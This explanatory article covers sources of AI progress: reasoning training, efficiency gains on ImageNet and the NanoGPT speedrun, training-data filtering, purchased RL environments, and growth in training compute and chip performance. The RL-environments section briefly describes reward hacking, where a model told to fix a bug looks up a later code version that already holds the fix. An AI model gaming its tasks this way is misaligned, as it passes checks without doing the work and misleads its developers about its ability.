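Refinements can also give a model new abilities, and reasoning models are the biggest recent example. The text used in pre-training rarely shows every step of someone's thinking. OpenAI further trained its o1 model on worked-out chains of thought, then used reinforcement learning. In that stage, an automatic checker scores the final answer, so training can strengthen whatever intermediate steps tend to lead to a correct one, such as testing a result or going back to try another approach.

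In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to measure the gain from reasoning training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for a family of models without reasoning training. They then used the curve to estimate how much compute such a model would need to match a reasoning model's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 did as well as the curve predicted for a model with about nine times the compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

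Ho and Berg compared two Claude models from Anthropic and estimated a gain of about 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100 depending on the test and the amount of thinking. The newer model could run with or without extended thinking, so they could separate the effect of training from that of thinking for longer. Each accounted for about half of the gain, or roughly threefold, since the two gains multiply.

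The tenfold figure is very rough because Ho and Berg had few models to fit a curve to, had to guess which base model each reasoning model came from, and ignored other improvements made in the same period. The second half of the gain also requires more computation, since extended thinking made the newer Claude model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord stresses that this extra computation is needed every time users run the model, whereas a better architecture adds none after training.

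The gain also varies a lot by task. In about 10% of the tests that Ho and Berg looked at, reasoning models did no better. The models showed little gain on a test of creative writing and another of guessing where a photograph was taken. The gains were much larger in mathematics and programming, probably because a computer can check the answers. Most tests for AI have clear right answers, so the average across tests may overstate the benefit for everyday work.

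At first this training was cheap. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement learning for its R1 model, when leading labs often spent tens of millions on pre-training. Developers then scaled it up. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 in 2025 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model.

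The leading companies publish few details, but their models in late 2026 still appear to be transformers, often with a mixture-of-experts design, that developers pre-train on text and then train extensively with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning now includes tasks that involve tools and code as well as single questions. OpenAI has also developed ways to train models on answers that are hard to check, and it used them for its Mathematical Olympiad system.

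On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 two years later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the start of faster progress to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Either that date is imprecise or something besides reasoning training was already speeding up progress.

### Measuring the gain on ImageNet

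Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, 79.1% by the top-5 measure, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They trained newer networks and stopped each one as soon as it reached that accuracy, then multiplied the arithmetic operations (FLOP) per image by the number of images the network had seen. Because they used the same set of images throughout and counted operations rather than time, neither different data nor faster hardware can explain the drop.

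| Network | Reduction in passes through the data | Reduction in arithmetic per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed more arithmetic per pass than AlexNet, but it learned so much faster that it needed less in total. Most of EfficientNet's saving also came from learning more from each image. Hernandez and Brown credited batch normalization, residual connections, sparser connections between units, automated searches for good designs, and choosing the right size of network for the task. This is informed judgement, because they didn't test each one separately.

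The 44-fold figure is sensitive to how training is done. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have cut the saving to 30-fold. Smoothing the schedule of step sizes often changed a newer network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. However, the rate of progress was nearly the same with a harder accuracy target. The method also leaves out the value of achieving something for the first time. Because it starts with AlexNet, it can't measure how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to reach the same accuracy.

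### Measuring the gain in a small language model

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon, offers a similar test for language models. Entrants compete to train a small model to a loss of 3.28 in the least time, using a fixed collection of web text and eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model may use no more than about 124 million parameters per token, and every record comes with its code. According to METR, 36 people set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

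In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach (2026) used these records to estimate progress with the data and model size held fixed. Gundlach had Anthropic's Claude sort the records by their main type of change, and used AI tools to estimate each record's training FLOP. Changes to the architecture contributed the most. Nearly all of the speedup came from needing fewer operations, and better use of the chips added only a factor of about 1.1. That factor looks a little low, given that Byrnes mentions one upgrade of a standard software library that made training 9% faster, and *Aster* (2026), which describes an AI research system, reports another 1.6% gain just from improving how the code used the chips' memory.

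Gundlach found that efficiency improved by about 1.6 times a year. The contest itself got 31 times faster in under two years, which would be more than sixfold a year, but its starting code was modelled on GPT-2, from 2019, and many early records just brought that code up to date. Gundlach therefore spread the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. This is sensible for measuring how fast the field moves, but the yearly rate depends heavily on the start date.

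METR's breakdown of the records supports this reading. Techniques that entrants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing ideas made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest made it 1.6 times faster. Fairly routine changes accounted for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speedup. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention (Muon), compared with a third of the later ones. By October 2025 the changes included shortcuts between distant layers, attention limited to nearby tokens, and lower-precision arithmetic for part of the network, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

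The speedrun rate agrees with the 1.58 times a year that Gundlach derives from the team's earlier experiments for models of about this size, but the match is weaker than it looks because those experiments start in 2012 and include the switch to transformers. For 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the experiments imply a 2.85-fold total gain, while the speedrun rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. Some of the difference may come from tricks that work only in this contest, though the experiments probably also missed some real improvements.

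Holding the data and model size fixed also leaves a lot out. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy reported that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $73, down from about $43,000 in 2019. The cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year, but much of that drop came from cheaper computing and better training text.

The biggest doubt is whether results from such a small model carry over to large ones. Entrants can tune settings very precisely for one model, one dataset and one loss target, and Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the tricks probably won't work at larger scale. When contestants tried their methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were similar but slightly smaller. That model is still tiny compared with leading ones, and the contest tests only pre-training, not reasoning training.

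## Where did the training data come from, and what did it add?

Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun all train on the same text, but developers of full-size models can also change the text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides improvements to training data into quantity, quality and coverage. Increasing quantity means adding more of what a developer already has, such as extra Wikipedia articles. Improving quality means using examples that teach the same skills at a higher level, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard maths problems. Widening coverage means adding knowledge or skills that the old data lacked, such as how to build a financial model in Excel when the data contained only finished ones.

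The boom began with photographs that people had labelled. Language models then learned from unlabelled web text, and by 2025 leading developers were also buying demonstrations and practice tasks from experts.

### From labels to plain text

Paid workers labelled ImageNet for a single task, recognising objects, and language researchers also needed new labels for each task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported that doing well on a language task usually still took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of that task. Such examples are hard to collect for tasks like critiquing a short story. A large model can also pick up accidental patterns in a narrow set of examples, so its test score may exaggerate its ability.

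GPT-3, built by Brown and colleagues, learned a wide range of tasks from unlabelled text. Users could put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model would follow the pattern without any change to its parameters. Prompted this way, GPT-3 scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. A system that was fine-tuned for such questions and could also look up documents scored 68.0%. On another set, Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored only 29.9% against that system's 44.5%, so labelled data could still help a lot.

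### The web as a training set

Most public web datasets start from Common Crawl, an archive of website snapshots collected since 2007 that anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers, which takes a lot of money and expertise.

The raw archive is full of menus, adverts and gibberish. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI avoided this problem by using only pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, in effect using Reddit users' votes as free quality ratings. OpenWebText, a public imitation of that dataset, has about 9 billion tokens.

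GPT-3 needed far more text. Brown and colleagues took 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, kept the pages that most resembled known good sources, and ended up with 570 gigabytes. They then added books, Wikipedia and a larger collection of Reddit-linked pages. The model trained on 300 billion tokens in total, but it didn't see every source equally often:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training | Passes through the source |
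|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books, first set | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books, second set | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on less than half of their filtered Common Crawl text, but went through Wikipedia more than three times. They accepted a little overfitting in exchange for better text.

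*The Pile* (2021) describes a public dataset designed to cover many kinds of text. Its 22 sources include medical papers, program code, court opinions and patents. GPT-2 and GPT-3 did poorly on text from many of these sources, and models trained on the Pile did much better than models trained on Common Crawl alone.

Later public datasets are much bigger. FineWeb, from 2024, has 15 trillion tokens, more than 1,600 times as many as OpenWebText. DCLM-Baseline, from the same year, has about 3.8 trillion, selected from a pool of 240 trillion.

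### How filtering works

FineWeb is a good example because its makers, at the AI company Hugging Face, tested and published each step. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trained pairs of small models on different versions of the data and compared their scores on standard tests. The pipeline works like this:

1. **Extraction.** A program pulls the main text out of each page's code and leaves out menus and other boilerplate. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but models trained on those did noticeably worse.
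2. **Basic filters.** The program drops adult sites, pages that don't seem to be in English, and pages that repeat themselves a lot. About 36 trillion tokens remained.
3. **Removal of duplicates.** This left 20 trillion tokens.
4. **Simple quality rules.** For example, the program drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. This left the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb.
5. **A classifier.** A small model predicts how educational each page is. Keeping only the pages with high scores produced a smaller dataset, FineWeb-Edu, of 1.3 trillion tokens.

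Comparing every page with every other page would take far too long, so step 3 uses a shortcut called MinHash. The program lists every run of five consecutive words on a page, turns each run into a number with a scrambling function, and keeps the smallest number. Suppose that a fraction s of all the distinct runs on two pages appears on both. The chance that the pages have the same smallest number is then also s. Penedo and colleagues repeated this with 112 different functions in 14 groups of eight, and counted two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. The chance of that is

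1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is about 5% for pages that share half their runs, 77% for pages that share three-quarters, and over 99.9% for pages that share nine-tenths.

Removing more duplicates didn't always help. The team first removed them across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest, and had only 4 trillion tokens left. Models trained on this text were hardly better than models trained on text with the duplicates left in. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that the program kept was worse than the 90% it removed, with more adverts and keyword lists. Good pages probably stay online longer, so they turned up again in later snapshots and the program deleted the older copies. Removing duplicates separately within each snapshot worked better.

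For step 5, the team had a large language model, Llama 3, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a model that needed much less compute to predict these ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored at least 3. Training on these pages instead of all of FineWeb, for the same amount of training, raised a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 33% to 37% (guessing gives 25%). It raised the score on ARC, a set of science questions, from 46% to 57%.

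The text in FineWeb was free, but rating all of it took 6,000 hours of H100 time, and the test models took about 80,000 hours. At roughly $3 an hour, the price implied by Karpathy's $73 training run, the rating would cost about $18,000 and the test models about $240,000.

However, a filter that improves data quality for one purpose can reduce coverage for another. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, while models trained on ordinary FineWeb were better at predicting forums and social media.

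Filtering may also become less useful as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. At 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions produced a better model than the unfiltered text, however long training went on. At 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually produced the better model. Even adding pages with their words in random order helped a model of that size after enough training, presumably because a page that mentions both "France" and "Paris" still connects the two.

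Mohri and colleagues predict that, for the whole 240-trillion-token pool, unfiltered text would beat a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. They estimate that the largest current pre-training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 2,000 times less, so filtering still makes sense. The prediction is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

### Experts and practice environments

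A lot of useful work never appears on the web in a form a model can learn from. Companies publish reports, but rarely a record of each step in writing them. AI developers now pay people to produce these records. Forethought mentions OpenAI's Project Mercury, which reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Scale AI used to rely on large crowds of online workers but has moved towards experts with professional credentials.

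Developers also buy RL environments. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build these environments for *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments*, which Epoch AI published in January 2026. An environment is the software in which the model acts, and each task consists of an instruction and a grader. In a copy of Airbnb's website, a task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader checks the answer. A website copy like this can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one, such as fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes.

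More than 35 companies had started selling environments, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Older data-labelling firms sell them too, and the labs build some themselves. The prices vary widely:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
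| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the ordinary price |

OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, so those alone probably cost it millions of dollars. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, according to a September 2025 report that Barber and Denain cite. Leading companies still spend much more on computation. The same article gives a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026.

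Training a model on a task can cost more than buying the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each 500,000 tokens long, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in concluding that cheap tasks are a false economy, and a lab may pay less than $15 per million tokens for its own computation. Still, spending anything close to that on a broken task would be wasteful.

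Many tasks are broken in some way. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Tasks also have to be neither too easy nor too hard. If all 64 attempts at a task succeed or all fail, training has no better attempt to reinforce. Several interviewees wanted an initial success rate of at least 2–3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached around 70%. Finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

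The first environments covered mathematics and programming. Newer ones cover office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. They mainly add coverage, which seems necessary because skills don't always carry over. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks were easy to make but didn't transfer as well to other abilities. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much capability each dollar spent on this data adds.

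### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

The term "algorithmic progress" usually includes gains from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that these gains make up a large part of it. Millidge thought few recent changes in method had had a massive effect, apart from the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, and that better data mattered far more than most of these changes.

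The main example of what data added is the gap between two open models, Llama 2 from 2023 and Qwen3 from 2025. Their architectures and training methods are nearly the same, but Qwen3 does far better on standard tests. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child who has spent years preparing for an exam, and Llama 2 to one who has never seen a school. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, which the tests don't cover.

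Spending on data also fits the argument. Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, which Millidge thinks came mostly from AI labs. But Millidge admits to presenting no detailed evidence, and the Qwen3 comparison doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, and more tokens mean more training compute for a model of the same size.

Steven Byrnes found the argument largely convincing. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes made a rough guess at how the cost of matching GPT-2 could have fallen 600-fold in seven years: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient code and 8 from better data. Anson Ho is more cautious in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho also gives data much of the credit, but points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic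 data and still found very fast progress.

### Testing models and data separately

Millidge proposed training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same amount of computation. In a September post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han (2026) ran a very similar test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a public model recipe (an architecture and its training settings) and a public text dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web dataset.

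They trained combinations of these at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. They compared the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, because comparing loss on one fixed text would favour models trained on similar text. To calculate a gain, they found the least compute the newer version needed to match the score the older version reached with a given amount.

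| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain in compute efficiency | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Better dataset | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Both together | About 15× | 1.57× |

The gain from data was 3.2 times as large as the gain from model recipes. Because such gains multiply, counting doublings is perhaps fairer. The gain from data is still larger by that measure, at about 3.6 doublings compared with 1.9 for recipes.

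The two gains also seemed largely independent, though they probably overlap somewhat. Patel and Han trained all 49 pairs of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and predicted each score by adding one number for the recipe and another for the dataset. This explained 88% of the variation in scores. The remaining 12% includes random noise, because they trained each pair only once. But the 88% figure probably understates the overlap, because fully independent gains should multiply to about 44, and the measured joint gain was only about 15 (1.57 multiplied by itself six times).

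Patel and Han stress that the biggest limitation is scale. Training Chinchilla took almost 60,000 times as much compute as their largest runs. They suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity for useless text, and results from Mohri and colleagues support this. Some refinements, by contrast, help only in large models or with long passages.

We also learn little from small runs about the value of more text. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has more than that, so the experiment mostly measured the quality and coverage of the text.

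The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile scored worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because patents and program code don't help much with simple questions in English. Patel and Han expect tests of coding or problem-solving would have given very different numbers. They also tuned only the most important training setting, the learning rate, so the gain from model recipes is less certain than their error bars indicate. Their 1.24-fold yearly gain is below the 1.6-fold gain estimated from the NanoGPT speedrun, where entrants tuned everything for one small model.

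Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. They think its main contribution may have been to make much larger training runs possible, and most of that work isn't necessary for a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. The experiment also leaves out expert demonstrations, synthetic data and all of post-training, where much of the progress since 2024 has happened.

### Better text or better use of text?

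Some apparent progress in data comes from using the same text more skilfully. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from Common Crawl, so the 12-fold gain comes largely from choosing existing pages better. Developers also have to decide how much of each source to include and how often to repeat it.

GPT-3's proportions were partly a matter of judgement. Google's *GLaM* (2021) tested each source on a small model before setting its share, and limited small sources such as Wikipedia so that they wouldn't be repeated too often. *Maximize Your Data's Potential* (2024) describes a more elaborate plan, in which training starts with varied web text and ends with more maths, code and encyclopedia articles. Proportions based on each source's quality and number of repeats gave better results than the sources' natural proportions.

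Repetition can cancel out the benefit of better text. *High Quality Many Epochs vs. Lower quality fewer epoch* describes a small experiment that compared versions of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. One version made roughly two passes through about 20 billion tokens from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Another made more than 30 passes through a higher-quality selection of only 1.26 billion tokens. The first version did better on every measure. But *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that up to ten passes through heavily filtered text can beat a single pass through a dataset ten times as large, provided that developers adjust the training method to suit. That gain depends on both the filter and the training method, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

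## How did the computing power used for AI grow so fast?

The experiments comparing old and new datasets stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest pre-training runs use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 50 million times as much. Epoch AI reports that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

Chips haven't improved nearly as fast as training runs have grown. The speed of a single AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Over six years, that growth makes a chip about 17 times as fast, while fivefold annual growth makes a training run more than 15,000 times as big. Developers made up most of the difference by buying more chips and running them for longer.

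### More money and cheaper computation

Training compute grows with both the money spent on a run and the computation that each dollar buys. Counting Epoch AI's growth rates for the two in doublings gives each one's share:

| | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 3.5× | 1.81 | 76% |
| Computation per dollar | 1.49× | 0.58 | 24% |
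| Both together | 5.2× | 2.38 | 100% |

On these figures, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and cheaper computation for the rest.

However, the 1.49 figure for yearly growth in performance per dollar covers only the years since 2023. Since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, or grown 1.32-fold a year. Using that rate gives 3.5 × 1.32 ≈ 4.6 and raises spending's share of the growth to 82%. The cost trend is also uncertain. Another Epoch AI estimate, based on models from 2016 onwards, puts the growth in training costs at only 2.4-fold a year. Combined with the 1.49, that gives 2.4 × 1.49 ≈ 3.6, and spending still accounts for most of the growth, at 69%.

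These costs are lower than the price of the computers because Epoch AI charges each model only for the part of the hardware's working life that its training used. GPUs account for about half of the cost, and other hardware and energy account for the rest, so the calculation also assumes that the rest became cheaper at the same rate as the chips.

The growth can also be broken down by how developers used the money. For leading models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Counted in doublings of computing power, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for a little over a quarter. The three rates multiply to about 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold measured for these models, because some data are missing for some of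 them.

The two divisions agree quite well. More chips and longer runs multiplied the number of chip-hours by 1.69 × 1.53 ≈ 2.6 each year. The price of Nvidia's top AI chip also rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, a factor of about 1.35 a year. Multiplying 2.6 by 1.35 gives 3.5, the same as the yearly growth in training costs. The periods don't match exactly, so some of this agreement is luck, but the calculation shows how spending could grow so much faster than the number of chips.

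### What a dollar buys

Performance per dollar has improved in jumps. Epoch AI estimated the computing power and price of all the major AI chips sold in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025. Average performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched from Nvidia's H100 to its newer Blackwell chips. Over the whole period, it rose by an average of 49% a year, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 66%.

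A comparison over a longer period gives much the same rate. The GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 in 2016, after inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, which is also an improvement of about 1.49 times a year over nine years.

These figures use the peak speeds that manufacturers list, and real programs run slower. The prices also aren't fully comparable. Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners for a TPU v6e, but what customers pay Nvidia for a GB300, which includes Nvidia's high profit margin. At those prices, the TPU offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar, but some of that advantage is a saving for Google that an outside customer wouldn't get.

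The measure also leaves out the savings from training with shorter numbers. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. A FLOP count ignores the length of the numbers, so developers who train with shorter ones can get more FLOP per dollar than the figure of 1.49 suggests.

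### How the chips improved

In a 2023 talk at the Hot Chips conference, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally estimated that the company's chips had become about 1,000 times faster at running neural networks in ten years. Dally split the gain as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Numbers with fewer bits | 16× |
| Instructions for matrix arithmetic | 12.5× |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× |
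| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× |
| All together | 1,000× |

Neural networks usually work well with rounded numbers. A parameter of 0.1372 can often be rounded to 0.14 without much harm, and a shorter number takes less memory, less time to move and a much smaller circuit to multiply. Shortening two numbers from eight digits to four cuts the single-digit products in long multiplication from 64 to 16, and a multiplier circuit shrinks in a similar way. Programs still keep some sums in longer formats, because small rounding errors would otherwise build up.

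Over the decade, Nvidia's chips went from using 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, so this change should have made chips only 4 times faster. Dally's factor of 16 therefore probably includes some of the speedup from other changes introduced with the new formats.

Matrix instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. To carry out any instruction, a chip has to fetch it, decode it and collect the numbers it needs. When an instruction does just one multiplication and one addition, this overhead takes about 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic, by Dally's figures. Since 2017, Nvidia's AI chips have included units that multiply small matrices with a single instruction. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and the chip fetches and decodes just one instruction for all of them.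 With the larger matrix instructions on later chips, the overhead falls to about a fifth of the energy used for arithmetic.

Smaller transistors were probably more important than their surprisingly small contribution in the table suggests. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 11 times as many as Nvidia's leading chip of 2012. Without smaller transistors, it would have had much less room for matrix units.

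The thousandfold gain also applies to running models under ideal conditions. Sparsity helps only when half of the parameters are zero in a regular pattern, which developers rarely arrange during training. Many training runs have also used 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Training without sparsity halves the H100's top speed, and using 16-bit numbers halves it again, which leaves a gain of about 250-fold for ordinary 16-bit training.

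Memory speed improved less than arithmetic speed, which is one reason methods that reduce memory traffic, such as FlashAttention, became so valuable. AI chips now use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right next to the processor. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second from this memory, 13 times the 2012 chip's rate of about 250. High-bandwidth memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip.

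Connections between chips became faster too. The eight H100s in a typical server can each exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with the others, and Nvidia's Blackwell systems connect 72 chips in this way. Faster connections matter a great deal when thousands of chips train one model, although they don't make any single chip faster.

### Training one model on thousands of chips

Krizhevsky split AlexNet between two graphics cards because it didn't fit on one. Large language models are also too big for one chip, by a much wider margin. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. A common training setup uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store its value, its gradient and the running averages that the Adam method keeps. That adds up to about 6.5 trillion bytes. An H100 chip has 80 billion bytes of memory, so it would take more than 80 of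 them just to store all this.

Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100 chips, more than 20 times as many chips as Google had used for a leading model in 2016 (Rahman, *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*). Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains how its engineers divided the work among the chips for the main part of training.

The first step is tensor parallelism, which splits the large matrices in each layer among the eight chips in a server. Each chip multiplies its own part, and the chips then combine their results. They have to exchange data several times in every layer, so tensor parallelism works best over the very fast connections inside a server.

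Next, they put 16 of these groups in a row and gave each group a share of the layers. In this method, called pipeline parallelism, the first group computes its layers and sends the results to the second, and so on, like an assembly line. It needs much less communication, because groups pass data to each other only at the boundaries between their layers.

These 128 chips hold one copy of the model. Meta ran 128 copies side by side and gave each a different part of the batch, about 131,000 tokens. After every round, the program averaged the gradients from all the copies so every copy adjusted its parameters in the same way. Apart from rounding, the result was the same as if one enormous chip had processed the whole batch of almost 17 million tokens. This method is called data parallelism.

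Together, the three methods split the training across 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips, which ran at about 41% of their top speed. The model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula C ≈ 6ND gives a training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so at 41% of that speed the whole run would take a little over two months.

### Where the other 59% goes

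Much of the loss comes from waiting. Chips may have to wait for data from memory or other chips, and one slow chip can hold up the other 16,383 because all the copies must finish before the program can average their gradients.

In a pipeline, the last group has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the first group has nothing to do while the last results move down the line. Suppose there are p groups and the program cuts each copy's share of the batch into m pieces. The share of time that each group stands idle is

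(p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

With 16 groups and 16 pieces, the groups are idle for 15/31 of the time, or 48%. Cutting the work into 64 pieces reduces this to 19%. But the number of pieces each copy can process is limited by the amount of text in a batch. Engineers also reduce the idle time by giving each group several thin slices of the model instead of one thick one, so that work reaches the later groups sooner.

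Adding more copies also has a limit. If the batch stays the same size, each copy has less work to do between exchanges of gradients, so communication takes up a larger share of the time. If the batch grows, each adjustment uses an average over more text. This makes the average more accurate, but once it is accurate enough, doubling the batch hardly reduces the number of adjustments needed. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384 with the same batch size, the chips' efficiency fell only from 43% to 41%, though keeping the loss that small took careful engineering.

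Large clusters also break down often. During a 54-day period, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one about every three hours. Hardware faults caused most of them. Even if each chip and the parts around it caused only one interruption every six years, a cluster of this size would still have one about every three hours. The program therefore saves its progress regularly, so that engineers can replace the faulty part and continue from the last save. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time training.

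More efficient use of hardware has contributed little to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that the share of the hardware's top speed achieved during training grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, though it had data for only 22 models.

Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at problems, which is easier to spread out because each group of chips can work on an attempt without waiting for the other groups. The chips that then update the parameters still have to work closely together.

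### Growth since 2012

The first well-known measurement of this growth gave a higher rate than any later one. In OpenAI's 2018 analysis, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since AlexNet, or more than elevenfold a year. The total increase was more than 300,000-fold in under six years. But they started from a network trained on two gaming cards and looked only at the largest runs, the last of which was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that used an unusually large amount of computation for its time.

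In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues collected data on many more systems, going back to the 1950s. Before about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, close to the pace at which chips were improving. After that, it doubled about every six months, or quadrupled every year. This supports the idea that growth sped up because spending rose, since training runs on nearly flat budgets could grow only as fast as hardware got cheaper.

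The later rate held up well as newer models came out. Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, repeated the analysis with models released up to May 2024 and recommended an estimate of four- to fivefold growth a year. The fivefold figure for language models since 2020 is at the top of that range. The trend is an average, so individual models can fall well below it, as GPT-5 did.

### Chips and data centres in 2026

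Researchers count the world's AI computing power in H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the H100's top speed in 8-bit operations counts as two. By the end of 2025, companies had bought more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Nvidia's chips accounted for about two-thirds of this capacity but only about half of the total number of chips.

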